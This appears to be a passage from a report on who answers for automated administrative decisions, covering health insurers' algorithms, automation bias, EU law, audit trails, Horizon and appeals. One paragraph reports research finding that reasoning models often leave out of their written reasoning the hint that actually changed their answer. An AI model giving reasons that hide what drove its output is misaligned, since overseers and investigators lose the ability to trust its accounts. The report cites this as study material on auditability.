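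The judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents showing whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also identify the people who developed the tool and the members of its internal AI Review Board, and disclose how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommended care. It does not have to disclose the source code, data or rules. The order expressly leaves open whether UnitedHealth used the tool to decide coverage.

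The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict, the tool naviHealth built. The increase suggests that the new arrangements changed outcomes, but it cannot show who decided any particular case. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of current and former employees had been involved in issuing the notices that ended coverage.

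A trial is at least a year away. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to seek class status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed in August, opposes UnitedHealth's attempt to add a late defence about the premiums its members paid.

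### Experiments on checking a machine's answer

Even reviewers with time and authority may trust a machine too much. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. It produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them, and errors of commission, in which they follow the machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether making people answer for their work reduces such errors. Students performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was usually right. Those who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. This supports holding reviewers accountable, provided it is for accuracy and not for volume, which Cigna's scorecards measured, according to former employees.

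*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction from an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904 people, confirmed this but also found *selective adherence*, meaning that participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, found neither greater adherence to the algorithm nor selective adherence. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

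People do not always trust a machine more than a colleague. They may defer to advice from either, so a reviewer might approve a caseworker's recommendation with as little scrutiny as a machine's. But when every recommendation comes from one decision rule, all the reviewers would be deferring to the same mistakes.

Training does not reliably stop reviewers from accepting wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and diagnostic advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of AI training. Doctors who received the model's ordinary advice scored about 85 per cent on diagnostic accuracy, while those who received advice with errors planted in three cases scored about 73 per cent. The sample was small and the cases were artificial, but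 the doctors were qualified to spot the errors and had more time than most claims reviewers.

When each case has only two possible outcomes, human review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the reversals are right. Overriding the machine more often is therefore not enough by itself. Suppose the agency's rule gets 5,000 of its 100,000 claims wrong and reviewers reverse 5,000 results at random. On average, they correct 250 errors and make 4,750 new ones, so the total rises to 9,500.

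Reviewers meet that standard when they have relevant information that the rule does not use. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But the combination tended to do better than either alone when the people had outperformed the AI on their own. HMRC's employment check worked for a similar reason, because it used tax records as well as travel data.

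### False security and the moral crumple zone

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the best-known case against relying on reviewers. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, others require that officials keep their discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that research supports none of these approaches. For example, London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often depart from risk scores, but many do so to detain people whom the software would have released, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining how the software reached its result can make people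 trust it more even when it is wrong.

Green's larger worry is that review makes a bad system acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. Green replies that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and that it then has to be accurate and fair in itself. He argues that if officials distrust a tool so much that they want staff to override it constantly, they should improve it or stop using it. He would require agencies to show that their proposed form of review works before they adopt a tool.

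The argument is persuasive about policies that assume people will catch errors, but less so as a general finding about people. Green cites a study in which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a child welfare screening tool. The Dutch experiments, published after his article, also found less automation bias than his summary suggests.

Green further argues that oversight rules move blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had named this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in a complex automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the system and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash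 of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the attention fell on the operators and pilots rather than on the design of their controls.

There is less evidence so far of individual reviewers being blamed for mass administrative decisions. The patients are suing Cigna and UnitedHealth, not the doctors who signed the denials, and Australia's two corruption findings concerned senior officials. Perhaps this is because it is hard to single out one reviewer when thousands of people did the same work. Reviewers seem to be at greater risk inside the organisation, where a manager can discipline an employee for missing an error that the employee had ten seconds to find, and outsiders may never hear of it.

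### Reviewing fewer cases properly

An agency can check some claims carefully instead of checking all of them badly. The 3,333 hours needed to spend two minutes on every claim would also allow 20 minutes on each of 10,000 claims. If the agency picks those 10,000 at random, they will contain about 500 of its 5,000 errors. If it can identify doubtful cases well enough for the 10,000 to contain half the errors, one in four of those claims will have been decided wrongly. Reviewers can then correct far more errors, and they have better reason to stay alert.

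A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening suggests that people can review every case effectively when software selects which cases get a second reviewer. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report on almost 106,000 women in *Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence Trial*. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, as is normal. In the other, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, then two radiologists read the scans with the highest score and one read the rest. Radiologists in the second group did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the first group, with a similar rate of false alarms.

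The radiologists were specialists who looked at every scan, whereas an agency would leave most benefit claims unreviewed. The software's marks may also account for part of the gain. A rule can be wrong even when nothing suggests the case is doubtful, as with the household error in Medicaid. The agency therefore needs to review some claims that look routine, as well as those where a mistake would do the most damage, such as when a family could lose its whole income.

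Under this arrangement, a small team of reviewers can reasonably answer for the 10,000 files they have studied, but not for the other 90,000. The *rule owner* has to answer for those claims, having decided that they needed no review.

### When does EU law treat a decision as automated?

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, would limit the 90,000 unreviewed decisions. It applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may make such decisions only where a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

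Green objects that an organisation can avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. The EU's highest court has since narrowed that loophole. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay loans and sells these scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its methods only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it did not have the information.

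The CJEU (2023) held that a score is itself an automated decision if it plays "a determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. An organisation that produces such a score cannot avoid Article 22 just because someone else issues the refusal. The CJEU also described the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it.

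The judgment concerned one company that calculates scores and another that uses them. The same reasoning might apply to a clerk who approves results produced by their own agency, but the court did not have to decide that. It is also hard to prove how much a result determined the outcome. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the decision is in effect automated. But reviewers may agree with 99 per cent of results either because the rule is excellent or because they never check. An organisation could find out which by mixing in cases with results it knows to be wrong and counting how many its reviewers catch.

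Article 22 may still change. According to the campaign group EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission proposed weakening it in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but an early compromise text among the member states dropped that proposal. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and negotiations on the final law are still to come.

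The EU's AI Act describes what an overseer must be able to do. Article 14, which does not apply yet, covers high-risk systems, including many that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

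As written, these duties cover most of what a reviewer needs. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Neither article sets a minimum time per case. A deployer could give a trained reviewer with full authority ten seconds per file and argue that it had complied, though a regulator could reply that ten seconds is too short for effective oversight.

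## Can an audit trail show who decided?

An *audit trail* is the set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct how an organisation reached an outcome and who approved the rule behind it. The two tasks require different records, and many organisations keep good records only of how they reached the outcome. For example, a regulator who wanted to know whether a reviewer spent ten seconds or ten minutes on a file would probably look in the software's log. Sales counts such records among the benefits of automation, because they can let a citizen or a court see afterwards how officials used their power.

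### Case logs and rule logs

A *case log* records, for each case, the input data, the version of the rule, the result, the time and anything a person did. A *rule log* records, for each change to the rule, who proposed it, what it altered, who tested it, what the lawyers advised and who approved it. Software can write the case log as it runs, but people have to write most of the rule log, often while hurrying to launch something.

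An agency can have a complete case log and no record of who owned the rule. Auditors could use HMRC's files to sort 23,794 stopped Child Benefit payments by outcome, but no senior owner or committee was responsible for the procedure that stopped them. A case log can also identify the wrong person as the decision-maker. Cigna could presumably produce a doctor's name for each of its 300,000 denials. But if the doctors clicked through them in batches, as former employees say, whoever wrote the list of approved conditions had far more influence on the results than they did.

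Robodebt had a rule log only by accident, scattered through emails and drafts. A royal commission used its legal powers to put the log together, which someone disputing a single debt could not have done. The one formal record was a checklist with a ticked box for legal risk. A useful rule log would contain the legal advice itself, since anyone can tick a box. Albiston and colleagues report that many organisations practise "symbolic compliance", in which their audit reports do not match what they do.

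### Tracing one stopped payment

Suppose the agency with 100,000 claimants stops a woman's benefit in October because travel records suggest she has emigrated. In fact, she flew to Spain in March, came home by ferry and has kept the same job throughout. In its letter, the agency tells her only that she appears to have left the country.

An investigator uses the reference number on the claimant's letter to find her entry in the case log. The agency had matched her name and date of birth to an outbound flight on 4 March and found no return flight. Version 2.3 of the rule then stopped her payment at 2.14 a.m. on 6 October, and no official opened the file. The investigator now knows how the mistake happened but doesn't have anybody's name.

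The version number can be looked up in the rule log. Version 2.2 required a check of the tax records for a current employer before stopping a payment, while version 2.3 requires it only afterwards. An operations manager asked for the change because new staff could not do the check, and a deputy director approved it on 12 July.

The test results attached to the approval came from version 2.2. Out of 1,000 matches, the employment check had cleared 150 people, all of them entitled to the benefit. The agency stopped payments to the other 850, of whom 300 (35 per cent) were also entitled. Nobody had tested version 2.3, but the deputy director could have worked out that without the check the agency would stop all 1,000 payments, 450 of them wrongly.

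The investigator can now ask the deputy director whether he or she did that sum. If someone had removed the test results from the papers, the investigator would have to question that person instead, much as the Robodebt inquiries moved from the minister to the officials who briefed him. Each step depends on a few fields:

| Step | Minimum fields |
|---|---|
| Letter to case | Case reference, date and outcome |
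| Case to data match | Source of the data, date of extraction, values as received, fields compared |
| Data match to rule version | Exact version with its settings, time it ran, name and action of any official |
| Rule version to removed check | All earlier versions, what changed and when, who proposed it and why |
| Removed check to approver | Name, post and authority of the approver, and the papers he or she received, including legal advice in full |
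| Approver to test results | Version tested, cases used, expected and actual results, number of wrong outcomes |

The log has to keep values as received because software may use only part of what someone sends. Sales describes a British tax case, *HMRC v Tooth* (2021), in which a taxpayer had entered a loss in the form's blank space instead of the box HMRC wanted. HMRC argued that the return was inaccurate because its computer read each box separately. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because a document's meaning does not change when a computer reads it. A log containing only the box entries would have left out the taxpayer's explanation.

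A rule log can also miss changes that nobody proposed. HMRC's travel data began to cover five years instead of one without anyone at HMRC choosing the change. The log should therefore record what data each supplier sends and which dates the data covers.

### Rerunning the rule

If the agency has kept version 2.3 and the original data, the investigator can run the woman's case again. A different result would mean that the agency is wrong about the code, the data or the log. The investigator can also run every case through both versions and list the people whose result changes. That list shows how many payments the agency stopped because the deputy director approved the change. Making the list requires the data as they stood at the time, which many databases overwrite.

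The counting is harder when two changes interact. Suppose version 2.3 had also extended the travel search from one year to five, with a different manager's approval. With neither change, the agency wrongly stops 300 payments. Removing the check alone raises this to 450, and extending the search alone raises it only to 400, because the check catches most of the extra people. Both changes together raise it to 700. The changes add 150 and 100 errors separately but 400 together, so the other 150 come from the combination. Neither manager approved the combination, so the investigator needs a *rule owner* to question about it.

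### When a model will not repeat itself

An agency can also store and rerun a trained model if it keeps the model's *weights* (the numbers learned in training) and the software that prepares the data. Rerunning is even more useful here than with ordinary code, because reading the weights explains very little. Each retraining produces a new version that needs its own entry in the rule log.

Generative models, such as those that write text, are harder to rerun because they normally choose each word partly at random. Operators can turn this off by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, but the output may still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. The server processes several users' requests together, and how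 many it handles at once affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round at each step, so a different order can give a slightly different total and occasionally a different word. The researchers rewrote the arithmetic to remove this effect, and all 1,000 answers were then identical, though they took longer to generate.

An agency that runs its own model can therefore make its outputs repeatable, but one that rents a model over the internet usually has to accept the vendor's set-up. Such an agency should at least store every output, because it may not be able to reproduce them. An investigator can still learn something by running the same case many times. If the model refuses a claim in 4 of 100 runs, the original refusal was bad luck, whereas 96 refusals would point to a systematic cause.

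The name of a rented model may not identify what ran. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) examined 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the AI company Anthropic reported that it had sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to wrongly configured servers, affecting 0.8 per cent of requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. A customer's log would probably have contained the same model name throughout.

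A deployer can detect some of these changes by running a fixed set of test cases every day and keeping the results. It can also ask the vendor to agree in advance on what may change. Albiston and colleagues mention one such method from medical device regulation, the predetermined change control plan, as a structured way to assess modifications and decide when a system needs recertifying. But no test lets an investigator rerun last year's cases on a model the vendor has withdrawn.

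Many models can also write out reasons for an answer, but an agency that files these as the explanation may be leaving out what caused the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning about 25 per cent of the time and in DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, but the researchers knew what had caused the answers only because they had changed the input and run the question again. An investigator should trust that kind of comparison more than the model's written reasons.

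### Post Office Horizon and disputed logs

All of this assumes that the log is accurate. Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built for the British Post Office, calculated how much money each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office held the postmaster liable, and sometimes alleged theft or fraud. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, states that the Post Office relied on Horizon data in prosecutions in England and Wales from 2000 to the autumn of 2013. The Post Office used the data as proof that money had really gone missing, and courts convicted hundreds of people.

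Horizon kept extensive records, but they were not reliable enough to show what the prosecutors claimed. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser, ruling in a group action by postmasters, found that bugs could cause false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could add, change or delete branch data remotely without the postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. In the older version of Horizon, an entry Fujitsu inserted could look as if it came from the branch, so the field that should have identified who acted could show the wrong name, possibly the defendant's.

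Fujitsu also held more detailed transaction data and a log of known errors. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to disclose problems with Horizon, and that in many cases nobody had obtained the detailed data for the trial. In those cases, a better log would not have helped the postmasters unless their lawyers had received it.

Payne (2025) reported in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* that the inquiry's first volume found that the Post Office's leaders should have realised Horizon had faults, yet they "maintained the fiction" that its figures were always right. According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, police are waiting for the inquiry's final report before they recommend any charges. They have warned that without nearly twice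 as many investigators there will be no prosecutions for another five years.

### The presumption that the computer was right

English law made Horizon's records harder to challenge. Section 69 of a 1984 Act had required anyone who relied on a computer-produced document in court to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's advice, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it may not have been. The side relying on the computer must then prove that it was.

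A briefing on the presumption that computers are reliable argues that defendants often cannot get the evidence they need to rebut it when a large institution operates the system. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, wants to shift the burden of proof, partly because even a software expert may struggle to explain how an algorithm works.

Returning to the old rule has drawbacks, however. The government notes that section 69 might now cover text messages and emails, and that computer evidence is common in high-volume prosecutions such as driving offences. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of automated fraud detection, and excluding photographs, messages and breathalyser readings. This limit seems sensible because it covers the conclusions a decision rule produces and leaves out most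 material that a device merely stores.

The government stopped taking views in April 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment that would have abolished the presumption. Courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it or reasonably could, or if they were satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment, expecting the government to change the rules of criminal procedure instead. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the postmasters, said that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and "their criminal processes have not ground to a halt". Elsewhere in the debate, he was inclined to give the minister the benefit of the doubt about using procedure rules, but he called the presumption an "absurdity" because computer evidence is often unreliable.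 Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a computer error without proper access to the system.

On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rule changes for ministers to discuss with these peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The drafts would help enforce existing law by encouraging compliance with conditions already in statute, but would not reverse the presumption. The committee's next package, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, did not include even these modest changes. It did not alter the part on hearsay, where they belonged.

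### Proving that everyone got the same rule

Cryptography can reduce outsiders' need to trust an organisation's own records. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues describe how an agency could prove that it applied one rule, fixed in advance, to everyone, even if it has to keep the rule secret.

Before deciding any cases, the agency uses a mathematical function to turn the rule into a short code, which it publishes. Outsiders cannot read the rule from this code, called a *cryptographic commitment*, but if the agency later produces a different rule, the codes will not match. The agency makes similar commitments to each person's data and result. It then publishes a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets anyone verify that the committed rule produces that result from those data without seeing either the rule or the data. A court or auditor with the right authority can still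 inspect both. If the rule includes a lottery, the agency also has to show that it did not choose the random numbers to get the results it wanted, for example by combining its own committed number with one that someone draws in public afterwards.

Kroll and colleagues call the resulting property *procedural regularity*. Checking for it would expose an agency that made secret exceptions for friends or changed the rule halfway through the year. If the Post Office had published a commitment to each branch's records every night, it could not have hidden later alterations. However, a bug that originally recorded a false figure would still have gone unnoticed.

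The proof does not show that the rule is right. Robodebt could have passed every check, because it averaged everyone's income in the same way. The paper acknowledges this limit and explains that similar tools can verify other properties, including some forms of non-discrimination, if someone specifies them precisely beforehand. The method also does not cover work that people do by hand, such as HMRC's employment check. A commitment proves when the agency fixed the rule but not who approved it, unless the approver also has to sign it.

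### What the AI Act requires organisations to keep

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system works in use. The article lists minimum contents for these logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the match. The maker of a system that assesses benefit claims has more freedom to decide what to record.

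Articles 19 and 26 require the maker and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. That minimum is short compared with the cases described so far. Nick van Terheyden's dispute with Cigna ended seven months after his blood test, and Robodebt ran for four years.

The Act is stricter about technical documentation, which forms part of a rule log. The maker must keep it for ten years after putting the system on the market, and it must include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. An investigator arriving in the third year might therefore learn who tested the system but have no case logs left to rerun. The logging articles also do not require a deployer to record who decided to use the system or who chose the score below which it refuses a claim.

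Like the Act's duties on human oversight, these do not apply yet. When they do, they will not cover many of the simpler rules that agencies use, because the Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote in full. The Act probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula.

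## Can appeals and courts correct an error in the rule itself?

Suppose the agency's rule wrongly refuses 5,000 of 100,000 claims. If 2 per cent of those people appeal and 90 per cent of the appeals succeed, 90 people get their money and 4,910 do not. A perfect tribunal would help only ten more, so the number of people who appeal matters much more than how well the tribunal judges. At a 90 per cent success rate, about 56 per cent of the 5,000 would have to appeal to correct half the errors. If the agency leaves the rule alone, it may also refuse the same 90 people again when their claims come up for renewal.

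### Who appeals

Real appeal rates can be far below 2 per cent. Carney calculates that about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the external tribunal, even though it was free and informal. At that rate, two or three of the agency's 5,000 people would reach a tribunal. The figure was hard to establish because the department had not labelled the cases, so staff had to search files by hand for suspiciously steady runs of fortnightly earnings. Nobody knows how many people asked for an internal review and then gave up.

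Many more people appeal in other schemes. According to the health policy organisation KFF, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of private Medicare plans' refusals of treatment requests in 2023. The insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the refusals appealed, or nearly one in ten of all refusals. The appeal rate may be higher because doctors can help and patients are often still waiting for the treatment.

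Carney attributes the low rate in Robodebt partly to *administrative burden*, the effort and stress of learning about a government process and complying with it. People had to go through two internal reviews before reaching the tribunal, although the law required only one. This burden falls hardest on people with little money or little confidence in dealing with officials.

The people who appeal are therefore an unusual group, more likely to have kept their payslips, found an adviser or lost a large sum. If the rule mainly misjudges people who have difficulty reading the agency's letters, the appeals may include hardly any of them, and the agency could study every appeal carefully and still miss the fault.

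### Why an agency can lose cases and keep its rule

Suppose each wrongful refusal is worth £1,000. Conceding the 90 appeals costs the agency £90,000, while admitting that the rule is wrong costs £5 million. By conceding early, the agency also avoids a ruling from a higher court that everyone else could rely on. Lawyers call it *non-acquiescence* when an agency accepts the result in one case but refuses to apply the reasoning to others. Carney counts around 210 first-level tribunal rulings against Robodebt, none of which the government appealed.

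An error in the rule can survive many successful appeals even when officials act in good faith. The official who handles an appeal may see only that the claimant has supplied a missing document, then correct the file and close it. Unless someone compares the successful appeals, the agency can record 90 separate corrections without noticing that the errors had the same cause.

Australia has since tried to connect the two. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, can publish important rulings in social security cases. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and departments, and a department that receives a report has three months to explain what it has done. The first report, in December 2024, followed a ruling that a recipient's earnings had apparently been assigned to the wrong fortnights. According to Carney, the department suspended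 recovery of the affected debts reasonably promptly. But the tribunal did not detect that the automated system for cancelling jobseekers' payments had been operating unlawfully since April 2022. The tribunal can only report problems that appear in its cases, and the new law does not guarantee that the department will change the rule.

British ministers have also resisted changing a system because of its size. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for four working mothers whose Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, fluctuated because of when their wages arrived. If payday fell on a weekend, the employer might pay early, and the software counted two months' wages in one assessment period. Carney reports that ministers successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much. The government did change the regulations so that officials could move a monthly wage into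 a different period. This helped other people in the same position but left the basic design in place.

### Judging a case and making a rule

In an appeal, a reviewer decides whether an official applied the law correctly to one person's facts. A legislature, or an agency that consults the public first, normally decides what the rule should be for everyone. American constitutional law has separated these two tasks since the early twentieth century. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Denver had to give landowners a hearing before charging each of them for paving a street. Seven years later it held that Colorado could raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent without hearing any of the owners, reasoning that a rule affecting so many people was a matter for politics.

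Danielle Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that when programmers translate a policy into code, they may change it in ways that neither public comment nor individual appeals review. The agency doesn't publish the code for comment as it would a new regulation, and appeal hearings consider a person's own circumstances without examining the code. Citron's main example is Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules between 2004 and 2007. Under one of them, the system denied Medicaid to women with breast cancer because of income limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law.

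American courts decide how much of a hearing someone is owed partly by weighing its benefits against its cost. Citron points out that this calculation gives the wrong answer if courts consider only one claimant. Paying an expert £20,000 to examine the software looks wasteful when the claimant has lost £1,000. But if the expert finds a fault that affects 5,000 people, the cost is £4 per person.

Her argument is most convincing when the code changes who qualifies, as it did in Colorado. An agency could hardly consult the public about every technical choice, and few people would read the consultation. The Colorado rules also contradicted a written law, and a court can correct that kind of error more easily than a coding choice that fills a gap in the law.

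Government policy also limits what tribunals can correct. Carney explains that an Australian tribunal reconsiders the whole decision but normally applies lawful government policy unless there are strong reasons not to in the individual case. The tribunal can therefore make an exception for someone the policy treats badly, but the policy stays the same for everyone else.

Courts can examine whether a policy is lawful, but Daly's *Accountable Automated Decision-making* identifies three limits on what they can do about an automated system. First, they usually cannot review a step that affects nobody's rights directly, such as software that chooses whom to investigate. Second, they work from the information the official had, which may not cover the software. Canada, for example, automatically approves the simpler visa applications for eligibility and sends the rest to officers. An officer who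 sees only difficult cases might become more suspicious of all of them, but no single applicant's file would show this. Third, a court often has no useful remedy. If a faulty algorithm has already graded a whole year's school exams, a judge can declare the method unfair but is very unlikely to order a university to admit thousands of students.

Daly's example of a successful case is *Barre* (2022), in which two women had lost their refugee status in Canada. The government had matched their photographs with those of Kenyan students, and the women suspected that it had used facial recognition. The judge set the decision aside mainly because the refugee tribunal had not adequately explained why it refused to look into this. The ruling helped the women, but the court did not have to decide whether the government could keep using such software.

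### A letter that was not a decision

In Australia, an appeal also usually requires a "decision" to appeal against. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a taxpayer who owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. He asked the tax office to cancel the interest. In December 2014 an officer typed details into a template, and a computer generated a letter that the officer did not read before it went out. According to the letter, the tax office would accept a payment of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest, by the end of January. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him it had issued the letter in error and agreed to cancel only part of the interest.

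All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt, but two ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of it. The officer had not considered the request, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to grant it, so the letter did not bind the tax office.

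Justice Kerr disagreed. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when departments already use computers to make decisions in bulk. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter and signs a version containing a mistake without checking it. Nobody would deny that such a letter was a decision. He also thought that letting officials escape what they had written by giving evidence about what they had been thinking would cause confusion. The majority expected this kind of situation to be rare, but Kerr doubted that.

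Kerr's argument seems better, at least where a person has relied on the letter. But the case is narrower than its reputation suggests, because an officer was involved and the question was whether he had used a particular power. The reasoning could also hurt an agency, which may have no valid debt to collect if a debt notice requires a mental process and nobody went through one.

Legislatures have largely dealt with the second possibility. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal from Pintarich, but the country's social security law already treats a computer's decision as the decision of the responsible official. In Britain, some tax tribunals had cancelled penalties because a computer had issued them instead of an officer. Parliament responded with the Finance Act 2020, which retroactively allowed the tax authority to automate such notices. As a result, most people could not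 benefit from a legal defect that might have undone a very large number of penalties.

In Australia, the legal meaning of "decision" can still prevent people from appealing. According to Carney, the department running Robodebt refused or delayed making the final decision that people needed before they could go to the tribunal. Some could only keep arguing with the department or give up. In 2024, the Attorney-General's Department asked whether the law should define "decision" more broadly, but this work was unfinished by 2026.

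Carney would let people appeal against the tool that sorts jobseekers into employment services, because the result affects whether they can meet the conditions for their payments. The same would not apply to software that selects people for fraud investigation, since a human investigator also has to choose where to look first. That distinction works only if selection has no immediate consequences, but HMRC stopped Child Benefit payments as soon as it had selected someone and finished its initial checks.

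### Sending a case back to the same program

An appeal is less useful if the person who hears it cannot change the result. Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian parliament, describes such a system in The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt*. In aged care, an assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers, and a program calculates the level of support, which the assessor cannot override. Chaney writes that the agency in charge of disability support wants to introduce a similar system. She says a departmental reviewer or the tribunal can only order another assessment, and the program then decides again.

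Chaney is a critic campaigning for a law on automated decisions, and her article does not cite the provisions that would limit the tribunal in this way. The details may also differ between aged care and disability support. If she is right, the limit is a major departure from Australia's usual system of review, in which the tribunal can make the decision itself.

Another assessment can correct a wrong answer. If the assessor recorded that a man could climb stairs when he could not, a second assessor may correct this, and the program will then give him more support. But if the program gives too little weight to dementia, each new assessor will enter the same correct answers and the program will produce the same inadequate result, however many times the tribunal sends the case back.

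There is a good reason to stop assessors and tribunal members from changing the amounts in individual cases, because people with the same needs might otherwise receive different support depending on who heard their case, and the budget would be hard to control. But that does not explain why nobody should be able to challenge the formula's weights. A government that stops tribunals from departing from the formula needs some other body to decide whether the formula is right.

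### Suing as a group

In a *class action*, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. The court must usually find that their claims share a question it can answer for all of them at once. In 2011 the US Supreme Court blocked a class action alleging that Walmart had discriminated in pay and promotion against about 1.5 million women who worked there. Walmart had left most of those decisions to local managers, and the Court found nothing to connect the separate decisions.

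A single decision rule provides that connection, which is a clear legal advantage of automation for the people it harms. If Walmart had used one scoring model to choose whom to promote, the question of whether the model discriminated would have mattered to all the women. A court in California accepted a similar argument about hiring software at an early stage of *Mobley v. Workday*.

Class actions have already succeeded against benefit formulas. In 2016 a federal judge in Idaho ruled in a class action by people with developmental disabilities, whose Medicaid budgets the state had set with a formula. He found the formula so unreliable that using it violated their constitutional right to due process. Each of them could have appealed their own budget, but individual appeals would have been a very slow way to establish that the state had built the formula from poor data.

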